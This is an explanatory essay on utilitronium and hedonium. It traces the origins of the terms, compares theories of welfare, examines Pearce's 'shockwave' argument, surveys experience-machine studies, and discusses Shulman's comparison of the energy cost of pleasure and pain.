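# Utilitronium and the hypothesis that some minds could be far more valuable than human minds

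## What utilitronium is, and three ways one mind could be more valuable than another

Utilitronium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much value as possible per unit of resource, such as energy, mass or computing time. Nobody knows how to make it. "Value" here means whatever is ultimately worth having, and philosophers disagree about what that is. The best-known version is hedonium, which is what utilitronium would be if pleasure were the only thing worth having.

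The idea of utilitronium comes from utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Welfare here means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Most utilitarian writing concerns people and animals as they are, but some utilitarians asked what their theory would recommend if technology were no longer a limit, and utilitronium was their answer. A related hypothesis is that some possible beings might matter far more than a human does, much as most people think a human matters more than a beetle. That hypothesis can mean several different things, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

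### Where the words come from

The model for all these words is "computronium", matter that computes as efficiently as physics allows. Asked on a mailing list whether he had coined the word, Leitl (1998) replied with a passage by the physicist Norman Margolus, who cited his own 1992 chapter. Margolus expected the large computers of the distant future to be crystals of identical computing elements, since identical elements are easier to design, build, test and control. Any irregularity a computation needed would go into the program, not the hardware. He thought a small chunk with molecule-sized elements would outperform all the computers of his day combined. The habit of picturing utilitronium as a uniform brick probably comes from this description of computronium.

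Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, defined "hedonium" in a March 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman 2012), as computronium optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy. He defined "dolorium" as its counterpart for pain, and used the two terms to ask whether pleasure and pain would take the same amount of energy to produce. The *Hedonium* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits him with the term. It also gives a definition from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which hedonium is an arrangement of the universe's resources, and so more a state of the world than a material.

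Contributors to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, were already arguing about this substance in January 2011, under the name "orgasmium." They described it as uniform, with limited consciousness, and in a constant state of supreme bliss.

It is unclear who coined "utilitronium". The earliest dated record found is a wiki page at LessWrong (2010), created on 7 June of that year by a user called PeerInfinity. PeerInfinity noted that the concept was hard to find through Google but had come up in comments on the site, so the word is older than the page, though nobody seems to have recorded by how much. The new page already linked to "utilitronium shockwave", which means converting all matter into utilitronium as fast as possible, with the boundary spreading at close to the speed of light. Seven months later the philosopher David Pearce used the same phrase in an interview with Vallinder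 (2011), *Transhumanism 2011*. He put it in quotation marks, which suggests that it was already in circulation but doesn't show who coined it.

### Optimal by whose lights?

LessWrong Wiki's *Utilitronium* uses the standard example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips exist as possible. For that agent, utilitronium is paperclips. Paperclips have no feelings or wellbeing, but the definition doesn't require either.

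The example works because "utility" has two meanings. Decision theorists use the word for a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, whatever the outcomes are. Classical utilitarians use it for happiness. This difference was central to the 2011 argument about orgasmium. A LessWrong contributor objected to treating orgasmium and utilitronium as the same entry, because utilitronium serves its maker's utility and need not be sentient, while orgasmium must itself have experiences. Vladimir Nesov, who had rewritten the utilitronium page, answered that "bliss" or "happiness" would be a better word for what orgasmium experiences, since utility isn't necessarily something anyone experiences. Utilitronium in the broad sense can therefore be dead matter, but hedonium can't, because pleasure requires someone to feel it.

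According to LessWrong Wiki, an agent with more complex values has no uniform utilitronium, since no homogeneous arrangement would be best for it. This seems slightly too strong, because an agent that cared about both music and mathematics could fill space with repeated copies of a fixed mixture of the two. Uniformity fails only when repetition loses value, so that the thousandth copy of a symphony adds less than the first did. Many people do value things that way, and for them the most valuable arrangement of a galaxy's matter might look more like a civilisation than a repeating pattern. Whether to call that arrangement utilitronium is a matter of taste, but the definition used here still applies, because it requires only the most value per unit of resource.

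Even someone who cares only about pleasure has to specify what "most" means. An early draft of the LessWrong page described the classical utilitarian's utilitronium as computronium running minds that feel the highest pleasure any mind could feel. Shulman's definition is about pleasure per unit of energy, and the most intense pleasure may not give the most pleasure per unit. Suppose that a mind needs 1 unit of energy to run at all, and that a pleasure of intensity x needs a further x² units. Each unit of energy then yields x/(1 + x²) hedons (Alignment Forum defines the hedon as an abstract unit of pleasure), a quantity that peaks at x = 1. A budget of 100 units can run fifty minds at intensity 1, for a total of 50 hedons; ten minds at intensity 3, for 30 hedons; or one mind at an intensity of about 10, for about 10 hedons.

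In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) imagined self-replicating robots that spread from planet to planet making pleasure. If each further improvement takes more resources than the last, the robots produce more total welfare by leaving every planet short of its optimum and filling space with mediocre experiences. He allowed that over a finite stretch of time the balance shifts back towards fuller optimisation, because spreading further also brings diminishing returns. Nobody knows how steeply the resource requirements really rise, so it would be a mistake to assume that hedonium must consist of ecstasies.

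### Three theories of welfare

What utilitronium would be for a utilitarian depends on what makes a life go well, and there are three main families of answer.

The encyclopedia entry *Hedonism* describes the view in its widest form, on which only more pleasure or less pain ultimately makes a life, or the world, better. Friendship and knowledge are good because of how they feel or what they lead to. On this theory the optimal matter is hedonium, and nothing about the minds in it matters except their pleasure and pain, not even whether they think, remember or know that anything exists outside them. Some people accept hedonism about lives but reject it about the world, because they think beauty or fairness makes the world better even when it benefits nobody. They could agree that the minds in hedonium are very well off and still not want a universe full of it.

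Preference theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its subject gets what it wants. EA Forum gives preference satisfaction as an example of what "utilitronium" can cover when writers don't use it as a synonym for hedonium. The satisfied preference that takes the fewest resources to create might be a strange one, such as that of a mind that intensely wants a certain counter to read seven and is wired to a counter that reads seven. On the simplest version of the theory, this mind is doing extremely well, whether or not it feels anything. Most preference theorists try to avoid that result by counting only the preferences a subject would have if well informed, or only those about its own life. Some go further and deny that creating a new desire along with its satisfaction does any good, in which case there is no reason to manufacture such minds.

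Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and usually pleasure. On this view, the optimal matter would have to contain whole lives, and probably whole societies, with real things to discover and real people to befriend. It would need far more resources per mind than hedonium does, though efficient computers might still run it with far fewer resources than biology needs, provided that friendships between simulated people count as friendships.

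These theories mostly recommend the same things in ordinary human life, because people with friends, knowledge and fulfilled wishes also tend to be happier. Their recommendations could diverge if engineering made it possible to produce pleasure without those other goods. Anyone able to do that would have to decide whether pleasure matters in itself or is only a sign that a life is going well.

### Whether new beings count

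Whether anyone should make utilitronium depends on how to count beings who don't exist yet, as well as on a theory of welfare. Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, and the welfare of newly created beings counts the same as anyone else's. Under a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

Suppose a civilisation has a total welfare of 100. It can turn a lifeless galaxy into hedonium with a welfare of 1,000, but doing so would lower its own members' welfare by 10. A total utilitarian would favour the project because it raises total welfare from 100 to 1,090. Someone with a person-affecting view would see a loss of 10 to existing people and no gain to anyone, because without the project the hedonium minds would never exist to miss out on bliss.

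Read strictly, the person-affecting view also gives no reason to avoid filling the galaxy with dolorium, because the minds in agony wouldn't have existed otherwise. Few people can accept that, and many defenders of the view therefore add an asymmetry, in which a new being's misery counts against creating it but its happiness doesn't count in favour. Critics find the asymmetry hard to justify except by saying that it gives the right answers.

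Under the person-affecting view, we have no duty to create minds full of bliss. But once such minds exist, or are certain to, their welfare counts in full, so even someone who would never have built them may owe them a great deal.

### Efficiency, capacity and status

"Some minds could be far more valuable than ours" can mean that a being turns resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do. It can also mean that the being has a greater welfare capacity, which is the range between the best and the worst that things can go for it. Or it can mean that the being has a higher moral status, so that its interests count for more than equally strong human interests. An argument for one of these claims doesn't establish the other two.

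Four invented beings illustrate how the three ways differ. The welfare figures are for one year of life, and a being's weight is the number by which each unit of its welfare is multiplied.

| Being | Best year | Worst year | Energy for a best year | Welfare per unit of energy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | −10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Mote | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Titan | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
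| Seraph | 10 | −10 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose 2,000 units of energy are available to create beings and give each of them its best year. That is enough for 200 humans, with 2,000 units of welfare in total, or for one Titan, with 1,000. It is also enough for 200 Seraphs, whose 2,000 units count as 6,000 after weighting, or for 20,000 Motes, with 20,000 units. The Motes have by far the highest total, although each has a tenth of a human's capacity.

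Now suppose that one of each already exists, all four are in their worst state, and a rescuer can raise only one to its best state. Each rescue would take the same resources. The human would gain 20, the Mote 2, and the Titan 2,000. The Seraph would gain 20, which counts as 60. The rescuer should therefore save the Titan, even though creating a Titan yielded the least value for the resources used.

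Finally, suppose each of them has a headache that lowers its welfare by exactly 1, and there is only one painkiller. Efficiency and capacity make no difference here, because the harm is the same size in every case. The Seraph gets the painkiller because its headache counts as 3.

Let b be the value of a mind's best year, m that of its worst, c the energy a best year uses, and w the mind's weight. Minds are then ranked by wb/c for creation, by w(b − m) for rescue, and by w alone for headache relief. The three rankings can coincide but need not. A person-affecting view gives no reason to create any of the four minds, but it doesn't count against rescuing them or giving them the painkiller.

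Utilitronium requires only efficiency. It could consist entirely of Motes, even though no single Mote would look impressive next to a human. The philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imagined being that gains more from any resource than others lose by giving it up, also requires capacity. A Mote could not be a utility monster because it gains nothing from energy beyond the first tenth of a unit.

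The weights are the most disputed column in the table. Traditional utilitarians set them all to 1, on the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration, but some philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, argue for unequal weights. Anyone who uses unequal weights has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If the Titan matters more because it can suffer more, the welfare figures already include that, and giving it a higher weight as well requires a separate reason.

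Debates about such matter and minds concern two questions. The first is whether they could exist. That depends on whether anything other than a brain can feel, whether pleasure can occur without most of the mind that normally accompanies it, and whether welfare in very different minds can be placed on a single scale, an assumption made in the table without argument. The second is what would follow if they did exist: whether anyone would have a duty to create them, how much existing people would have to give up for them, and whether a world with only such beings could be better than one that still had humans in it.

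## David Pearce's argument about converting the universe into bliss, and the objection that bliss is not enough

David Pearce argues that if hedonium is possible, classical utilitarians ought to turn as much of the universe as they can into it, though very few of them advocate this. *Social Media Pre-2014* (Pearce, 2013) collects Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013 in which he discussed this "utilitronium shockwave". Many people who hear the argument reply that a good future needs more than pleasure. This objection has a long history, which includes several surveys.

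### The argument for a shockwave

Pearce, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, makes his case in a few loose paragraphs. As a list of premises it looks roughly like this:

1. Total utilitarianism is true, and welfare is pleasure minus pain.
2. A given pleasure counts the same whenever and wherever someone feels it.
3. Hedonium would yield more net pleasure than any other use of the same matter, including human and animal lives.
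4. A sufficiently advanced civilisation could make hedonium and spread it with von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves.
5. So we ought to work towards a civilisation that converts all the matter it can reach into hedonium, as fast as possible.

The probes should travel as close to the speed of light as they can, because a star system that becomes hedonium a million years sooner gives a million more years of bliss. Pearce imagines them covering our galaxy, then the local cluster of galaxies, then the local supercluster. The accelerating expansion of the universe seems to put everything beyond that out of reach, although he adds that cosmology is in flux.

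The probes that would spread hedonium are less speculative than hedonium itself. The paper *Eternity in six hours* argues that a civilisation could send large numbers of replicating probes to other galaxies using resources that are small on an astronomical scale. Nobody has a comparable argument about how to make hedonium.

Pearce holds that a utilitarian may not discount the future at all, and the argument does need a discount rate close to zero. At 1% a year, bliss a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of its full value. Even at one part in a million per year, bliss produced when a probe reached the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, would count for about 8% of its full value. Pearce leaves aside uncertainty, which still allows a utilitarian to count far-off bliss for less because civilisation may die out before producing it. But with so much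 at stake, the project would be worthwhile unless its chance of success were tiny.

The first premise is the easiest to reject. Someone with a person-affecting view will reject it because they see no gain in creating new blissful minds. Someone who accepts it will find it much harder to deny that hedonium is a better use of matter than human lives. Evolution shaped brains for survival and reproduction, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also the most efficient way to make pleasure.

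*Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post addressed to effective altruists, proposes converting the universe into bliss as a goal for the movement. Pearce is more cautious. He thinks that even strict classical utilitarians should work for a milder kind of bliss for the foreseeable future, though they would still be obliged to pursue the distant goal, even if it takes millennia.

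### Why a negative utilitarian makes this argument

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, someone who gives priority to ending suffering, and he presents the shockwave as an embarrassing consequence of a rival view. He holds the "lexical" version of negative utilitarianism, in which any reduction in suffering outranks any amount of pleasure, and happiness only breaks ties. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview marking thirty years since his manifesto of that name, discusses this version.

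Negative utilitarians usually have to defend themselves against the "benevolent world-destroyer" argument, according to which, if suffering is all that matters, painlessly killing everyone would be a fine way to end it. Pearce replies that people should worry about classical utilitarians instead. Once suffering is gone, a negative utilitarian has no further duties, and whatever happy civilisation exists at that point can carry on. A classical utilitarian would still have to dismantle that civilisation, because its matter could be producing more pleasure.

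This comparison works only if suffering has gone for good. Suppose a blissful civilisation faces a one-in-a-billion chance per century that suffering will return. Under lexical priority, that chance outweighs all the bliss, so ending the civilisation painlessly would still be better. Pearce wants genetic safeguards to make suffering physically impossible, which would lower the risk but not to zero. He also says that non-existence would have been better than life as it has been, and regrets that the world has no off switch. So his view isn't obviously much safer than the classical utilitarianism he criticises. This doesn't vindicate classical utilitarianism, since both views could have terrible implications.

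### Gradients of bliss

Pearce wants life to be based on "gradients of bliss". Feelings that range from agony to delight currently guide what people do. He would use genetic engineering to raise the whole range until its lowest point felt better than the best moments humans have now. People would still notice when things went better or worse.

Suppose a person's moods now run from −10 to +10, and after the change they run from 90 to 110. Bad news that once lowered someone's mood from 0 to −10 would lower it from 100 to 90. The drop is the same size, so it could still signal that something needs attention. Pearce points to people with unusually high natural levels of happiness, such as Jo Cameron, as evidence that people can be happy by default without being uniformly happy. He wants scientists to study whether such happiness has hidden drawbacks.

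Uniform bliss has no such differences. A signal that never changes carries no information, so the feelings of a mind permanently at 110 give it no reason to do one thing rather than another. Pearce's real-world model is electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system, which he considers incompatible with intelligence or critical insight because it is always rewarding. He told Joy that rats will cross an electrified grid to stimulate themselves, but not to eat, even after days without food. He makes a similar point about orgasm, which isn't about anything (philosophers would say it lacks an "intentional object"). He expects natural selection to eliminate creatures that felt it constantly, while creatures with gradients of bliss could look after themselves and the rest of the universe indefinitely.

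This plausibly explains why blissed-out minds couldn't run a civilisation, but hedonium doesn't have to run anything. Unfeeling machines could build, power and repair it, and natural selection would then act on the machines. A classical utilitarian would also notice that a constant 110 is more than an average of 100, and that leaving out perception, memory and planning would save a great deal of energy, provided that a mind without them can still feel pleasure. So gradients of bliss are an alternative to hedonium only for people who already think there's no duty to maximise pleasure. Pearce thinks this because he is a negative utilitarian, and others do because they value intelligence for its own sake.

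### Is it the loss of self that puts people off?

Pearce asks why gradients of bliss appeal to at least some people while utilitronium appeals to almost no one. He suggests this is partly because people imagine losing themselves. If a person's body were turned into utilitronium, the bliss wouldn't seem to be theirs, whereas a happier version of them would keep most of their memories and values.

Pearce doesn't think this reaction deserves much weight. He doubts that the idea of an enduring self makes sense, and he observes that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lost their sense of identity during it. He asks whether anyone would want something far better to stop if it were available indefinitely. But people who wish a pleasure would last longer normally expect to return to ordinary life afterward, so their wish doesn't show that they would want it to last forever.

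Dead rock is a better test, because turning it into hedonium wouldn't destroy anyone's identity. If loss of self were the main problem, people should be enthusiastic about converting it. Pearce predicts that most people wouldn't care if some anonymous rock on the far side of the moon became utilitronium. He sees this as good news because it suggests a compromise in which the utilitronium shockwave spares the biosphere.

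The prediction is probably right, but indifference is an odd response to the most valuable substance there could be. If the rock were going to become dolorium instead, and contain a million minds in agony, most people would be horrified. So people can care about feelings inside moon rocks. Fear of losing their identity explains why they don't want to become hedonium themselves, but not why they care so little about hedonium elsewhere. They may accept the asymmetry between creating happy beings and creating miserable ones, or they may not think bliss alone is worth very much.

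### The experience machine and the boredom objection

The best-known argument that bliss isn't enough comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints a 1989 version in which you enter for the rest of your life and forget having entered. Everyone else has the same option, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

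Nozick expected most people to refuse because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they had done them, and because they want to be a certain sort of person. He thought someone who had been in the tank for years would be an "indeterminate blob" (quoted in God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine*), and not brave, kind or witty. If pleasure were all that mattered for a person's welfare, refusing would be a mistake.

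In Nozick's experience machine, you would still seem to have friends and projects, and your days would differ from one another. A mind in hedonium might experience none of this. So anyone who thinks the machine leaves out something important should think that hedonium leaves out more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a related argument about whole futures in *Value is Fragile*, on Read the Sequences. He thinks human values have many components, and that losing just one could make a future worthless. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about how discovery and love feel, but not about whether anyone discovers or loves anything, would become what Yudkowsky calls "its own experience machine." He also describes the opposite case, a mind that makes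 real discoveries but has no experiences with which to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

Yudkowsky rejects the reply that any intelligent being would get bored because boredom is useful. He argues that an agent needs curiosity to try various options and find the best one, but after that it does better by sticking with it. For example, a diner who only wanted good food would try twenty restaurants and then eat at the favourite forever. Humans want novelty for its own sake, but he regards this as an accident of how we evolved and sees no reason to expect other minds to share it.

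The claim that value is fragile is stronger than the claim that it is complex, because it also depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose a civilisation scores 10 each for pleasure, variety and contact with reality, while a universe of hedonium scores a million for pleasure and 0 for the other two. Adding the components gives the civilisation 30 and the hedonium a million, whereas multiplying them gives the civilisation 1,000 and the hedonium 0. Someone who adds them can therefore believe that variety and contact with reality matter and still prefer hedonium, provided there is enough of it. Yudkowsky's argument implies that hedonium is worthless, and that conclusion requires something like multiplication.

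The dislike of repetition also applies more naturally to a single life than to a universe. Hedonium could consist of countless short-lived minds that each have one blissful experience. None of them would repeat anything, so the repetition would exist only for an observer who compared them. People don't usually think that a child's happiness is worth less because another child feels the same way.

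### What people value and what is good

Even if Yudkowsky is right about human values, hedonism could still be true, because the psychological claim that humans value variety doesn't imply the ethical claim that variety is good. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't making a mistake. The more careful version of Nozick's argument is an inference to the best explanation: so many people care about reality for its own sake because it really is good for them.

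Yudkowsky would not be impressed by the distinction. He thinks that any standard for calling one future better than another has to be physically represented somewhere, and that ours exists only in human brains. Pearce, by contrast, told Joy that value and disvalue are objective features of reality, and that anyone in agony knows this directly. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* defends a similar position, on which goodness may be identical to pleasure. If that is right, a survey showing that people want other things would not be evidence about what is good. But hedonists can't rely too heavily on this reply, because their own evidence also comes from how things seem to us. It seems obvious that pleasure is good, and to many people it seems nearly as obvious that being deceived for a lifetime is bad.

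Hedonists therefore also try to explain the second impression away. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people refuse the machine because the thought of entering it is unpleasant, so the refusal itself comes from a desire for pleasure. This is a complete explanation only if pleasure lies behind every desire, which is hard to show. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggested that people confuse a life that does more good for others with a life that is better for the person living it. The reply that has produced the most research is that people refuse because of status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are simply because they are that way.

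### The experiments

If status quo bias explains the refusals, people who are already in the machine should want to stay. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by asking students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation. In the scenario, someone had connected them by mistake, and they could either return to reality or stay and forget what they had been told. In one version they learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, and in another that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

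Dan Weijers wanted a case in which neither option was the status quo. His 2014 study described a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Participants had to ignore the effects on other people and say what was best for Boris. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reprinted the study's wording and then changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides, reported two new surveys. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, dropped the simulated world.

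| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or the pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine, or leave for prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine, or leave for Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers 2014, 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers 2014, 82 students | The machine for Boris, with more pleasure | 54.5% |
| Hindriks and Douven 2018 | Enter the machine (short version) | 29% |
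| Hindriks and Douven 2018 | Take a pill that gives the pleasure without a simulated world | 53% |
| Rowland, 81 people online | The machine for Boris, with equal pleasure | Under 10% |
| Weijers, 140 Americans online | Enter a private machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 Americans online | The same, after all friends and family have entered machines of their own | 68% |
| Inglis, at a Chinese university | A future with every sentient being on a constant high | 5.3% |

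De Brigard concluded that refusing Nozick's machine is no evidence that people value contact with reality. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion as another possible cause of the refusals. His results don't quite establish that conclusion. As Rowland notes, the machine is the status quo in these scenarios, so status quo bias now favours staying in it. The prison result, which is sometimes quoted by itself, is also weak evidence about whether people value reality, because few people want to go to prison. And with 24 students in each group, a single answer changes a group's result by about four percentage points.

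Weijers's study gives a better idea of how much the bias matters. He changed Nozick's story in stages to reach the Boris case. According to his slides, removing the status quo accounted for only 12 points of the roughly 40-point rise, while removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 and having people choose for a stranger accounted for another 12. Of the people who refused Nozick's machine, 34% gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the worry that the machine might malfunction. When Guido Löhr tested philosophers for *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, they were no better than other people at keeping to the story's rules.

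Still, the majority who favored Boris's machine need not be hedonists, since someone can think that reality matters but that a large amount of extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland's own survey supports this reading, because far fewer people chose the machine when it offered no extra pleasure. The survey didn't offer "equally good" as an answer, which a hedonist would want to choose, though only one of the 73 people who chose reality indicated in their explanation that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that choosing reality in this version meant giving up no pleasure, so even a person who was 95% sure of hedonism would choose it in case hedonism was false. Rowland's result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't measure how much.

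Weijers's later surveys suggest that much of what people want from reality is other people. Acceptance of the experience machine rose by 26 points when respondents imagined that their friends and family had already entered machines of their own. This counts against Nozick, who wrote as if we would miss contact with reality itself, but it doesn't support the case for hedonium, which would contain no friends or family.

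The most useful finding for utilitronium may be that so many people accept a loss of truth in exchange for pleasure. More than half of Weijers's participants recommended a life without contact with reality to Boris, which would be strange if such a life were worthless, as the multiplying view implies. Most people seem to trade pleasure and truth off against each other, at least when life in the machine is rich and varied. When Inglis replaced that life with a high like that of heroin, almost nobody called the result a good future that we should want to achieve.

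Her question comes closest to asking about hedonium, but it still starts with existing beings who would have to give up everything else they do. Participants may also have pictured the high as boring or squalid, although in the scenario it feels wonderful. A cleaner survey would describe a galaxy that will otherwise stay lifeless and ask one group whether filling it with minds that feel only bliss would make the universe better. A second group would be asked the same question about equally happy minds with friends, projects and varied lives. If both groups were indifferent, it would probably be because people don't see much value in creating new beings. If only the first group were indifferent, that would be much stronger evidence that people think bliss is not enough.

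## Carl Shulman's comparison of pleasure and pain per unit of energy

A civilisation that could turn a lifeless galaxy into minds in bliss could presumably also fill it with minds in agony. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, the 2012 blog post that defined hedonium and dolorium, Carl Shulman compared how much pleasure and how much pain a joule of energy could produce. He expected the two amounts to be equal. If he is right, a hedonistic utilitarian can be fairly optimistic about a future that contains both hedonium and dolorium, because pleasure outweighs pain whenever hedonium gets more of the energy. Critics doubt his reasons for expecting equality, and some doubt that the comparison makes sense at all.

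### How much energy there is

Life on Earth uses very little of the energy available. Of the roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts the Sun gives off, plants and other photosynthesising organisms capture about 10¹⁴ watts, or one part in four trillion, and almost all other life depends on them. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts. If all of the Sun's output could be collected, it could power about 2 × 10²⁵ brains.

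Shulman cites *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) for the scale of these resources. Bostrom reached almost the same number by counting computations. He used estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars and so could support 10³⁸ minds at a time. He concluded that every second of delay in colonising it loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even if simulated people are impossible and each star supports only ten billion biological humans, the loss is more than ten trillion lives per second.

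Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than spreading as fast as possible, as in Pearce's shockwave. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction loses all of it. He reckoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

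Bostrom assumed that the future lives would be worth living. Shulman considered minds designed for pleasure or pain alone, and he expected them to produce more of it per unit of energy than brains do, for two reasons. Efficient hardware could run a copy of an animal's nervous system on much less energy, and engineers could then strip the software down to the features that produce the feeling. Bostrom's figures include neither improvement. His computer performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, while a brain that performed 10¹⁷ operations per second on 20 watts would perform 5 × 10¹⁵ per joule. Hedonium might therefore produce much more pleasure per joule than his figures imply, though nobody knows how much more.

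### The sum

Shulman let H stand for the hedons that hedonium produces per joule, and D for the units of pain ("dolors") that dolorium produces. The hedonic total for a colonised galaxy is then roughly

(energy for hedonium × H) − (energy for dolorium × D).

The total is positive if hedonium gets more than D/H times as much energy as dolorium. Suppose that a human brain at its happiest produces 1 hedon per second, which is 0.05 hedons per joule, and that hedonium is a thousand times as efficient, so H is 50 hedons per joule. Suppose also that a civilisation has one star like the Sun and uses a small part of the star's output for hedonium and dolorium.

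| Share for hedonium | Share for dolorium | D/H | Net hedons per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 | +1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 20 | −1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | −1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 1% | 2% | 0.25 | +0.95 × 10²⁶ |

Eight billion humans feeling constant delight would add 8 × 10⁹ hedons per second, far too little to change any figure in the table. Shulman therefore leaves humans out of the sum, along with animals and computers built for other work.

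Leaving out the other computers is riskier. If the rest of the star's energy ran human-like minds at their happiest, with the efficiency of a brain, they would produce about a tenth as much pleasure as the hedonium does. If hedonium were only ten times as efficient as a brain, those minds would produce about ten times as much pleasure as the hedonium. Leaving them out works only when hedonium's efficiency advantage is much larger than their energy advantage.

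### Why Shulman expects H to equal D

Shulman assumes by default, "by symmetry", that a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as pain. A feeling may count as pleasure or pain only if its subject can reflect on it, remember it and act on it. In that case, both need the same extra machinery, and neither takes less energy than the other.

The worst human pains seem stronger than the best human pleasures, which is the obvious reason to expect a difference. Shulman explains this by evolution. An animal that could still have ten offspring loses all ten if a predator kills it, while one successful mating gains it perhaps one. Natural selection therefore favoured making the pain of injury stronger than the pleasure of sex. He describes this as a solution to the control problem of allotting feelings so that an animal behaves in ways that spread its genes. Someone who builds hedonium doesn't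 have this problem and can choose whatever intensity of pleasure makes the best use of the available energy. The pleasures we know are therefore poor evidence of what is possible, and some possible pleasures might be intense enough to make great pain worthwhile.

If H and D are equal, the prospects look good to a classical utilitarian. Few agents want suffering for its own sake, and Shulman thinks quite weak benevolence could tip the balance towards hedonium. So could selfishness, if some agents turned themselves or copies of themselves into hedonium.

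The evolutionary explanation removes one reason for thinking that pain takes less energy to produce than pleasure. It doesn't show that the two take the same amount, and Shulman's argument that they do is mostly that he doesn't know of any difference.

### Could one of them be cheaper?

A commenter on the post, whom Shulman addresses as Gwern, thought that pain should take less energy to produce than pleasure. Far more states of a body are deadly than healthy, so perhaps far more states of a mind are painful than pleasant. Gwern put this in terms of entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit a given description. A tidy room has low entropy because few arrangements of its contents count as tidy, and keeping it tidy takes work. If pleasure likewise has lower entropy than pain, it will always take more energy to produce, whoever builds the mind.

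Shulman answered that pain accompanies bodily disorder only because it evolved as a signal of damage, so a designer need not copy that link. Gwern had also pointed out that stimulating a few nerves causes horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that heat and pressure are easy to detect at a particular spot, so direct links from them to pain could evolve, whereas the things that are good for an animal are harder to identify.

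His answer seems right about these minds. A brain in agony is highly organised, and a thoroughly disordered brain feels nothing. Pleasure and pain probably both require rare arrangements of matter, and nobody knows which is rarer.

Gwern next argued that a mind with accurate information about the outside world is hard to satisfy, because someone has to arrange the world to its liking. This matters for utilitronium if welfare consists of satisfied preferences, at least when those preferences concern more than the number on a counter. A hedonist can avoid the problem by building minds that perceive nothing outside themselves.

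Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, draws on neuroscience for another reason to doubt the symmetry, arguing that pleasure can occur without desire but suffering cannot. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still make the facial expressions of pleasure when they taste sugar, although they no longer try to get it. Rats on amphetamines press a lever frantically for sugar pellets, although they don't seem to enjoy the pellets any more than before. With pain, the unpleasantness and the wish to escape seem to occur together. Patients with damage to certain brain areas still feel pain but say it no longer bothers them, and rats with the corresponding area suppressed stop avoiding places where they get hurt.

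Shriver uses this to argue that researchers shouldn't assume that benefits to humans can offset the suffering of laboratory animals. It may also favour pleasure in Shulman's comparison. If suffering requires a desire for it to stop, while pleasure requires no desire, dolorium needs a component that hedonium doesn't, so D would be lower than H. The evidence comes from evolved brains, though, and Shriver concedes that later findings could undermine it.

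H and D also leave out the resources needed to design and build the hardware, as Knutsson (2017) notes in a reply to Shulman, and pain might be easier to engineer. Over a whole galaxy this would make little difference to the energy budget, because a civilisation needs to develop a design only once and can then copy it. It would matter more at the start, when a small or careless group might make dolorium before anyone had learned to make hedonium.

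### What is a unit of pleasure?

Knutsson mainly objects that nobody has said what hedons and dolors are. He asks us to imagine a dispute over whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, conducted in "fearons" and "pridons". To settle it, someone would first have to say how much fear equals a given amount of pride, and it isn't clear that this question has an answer.

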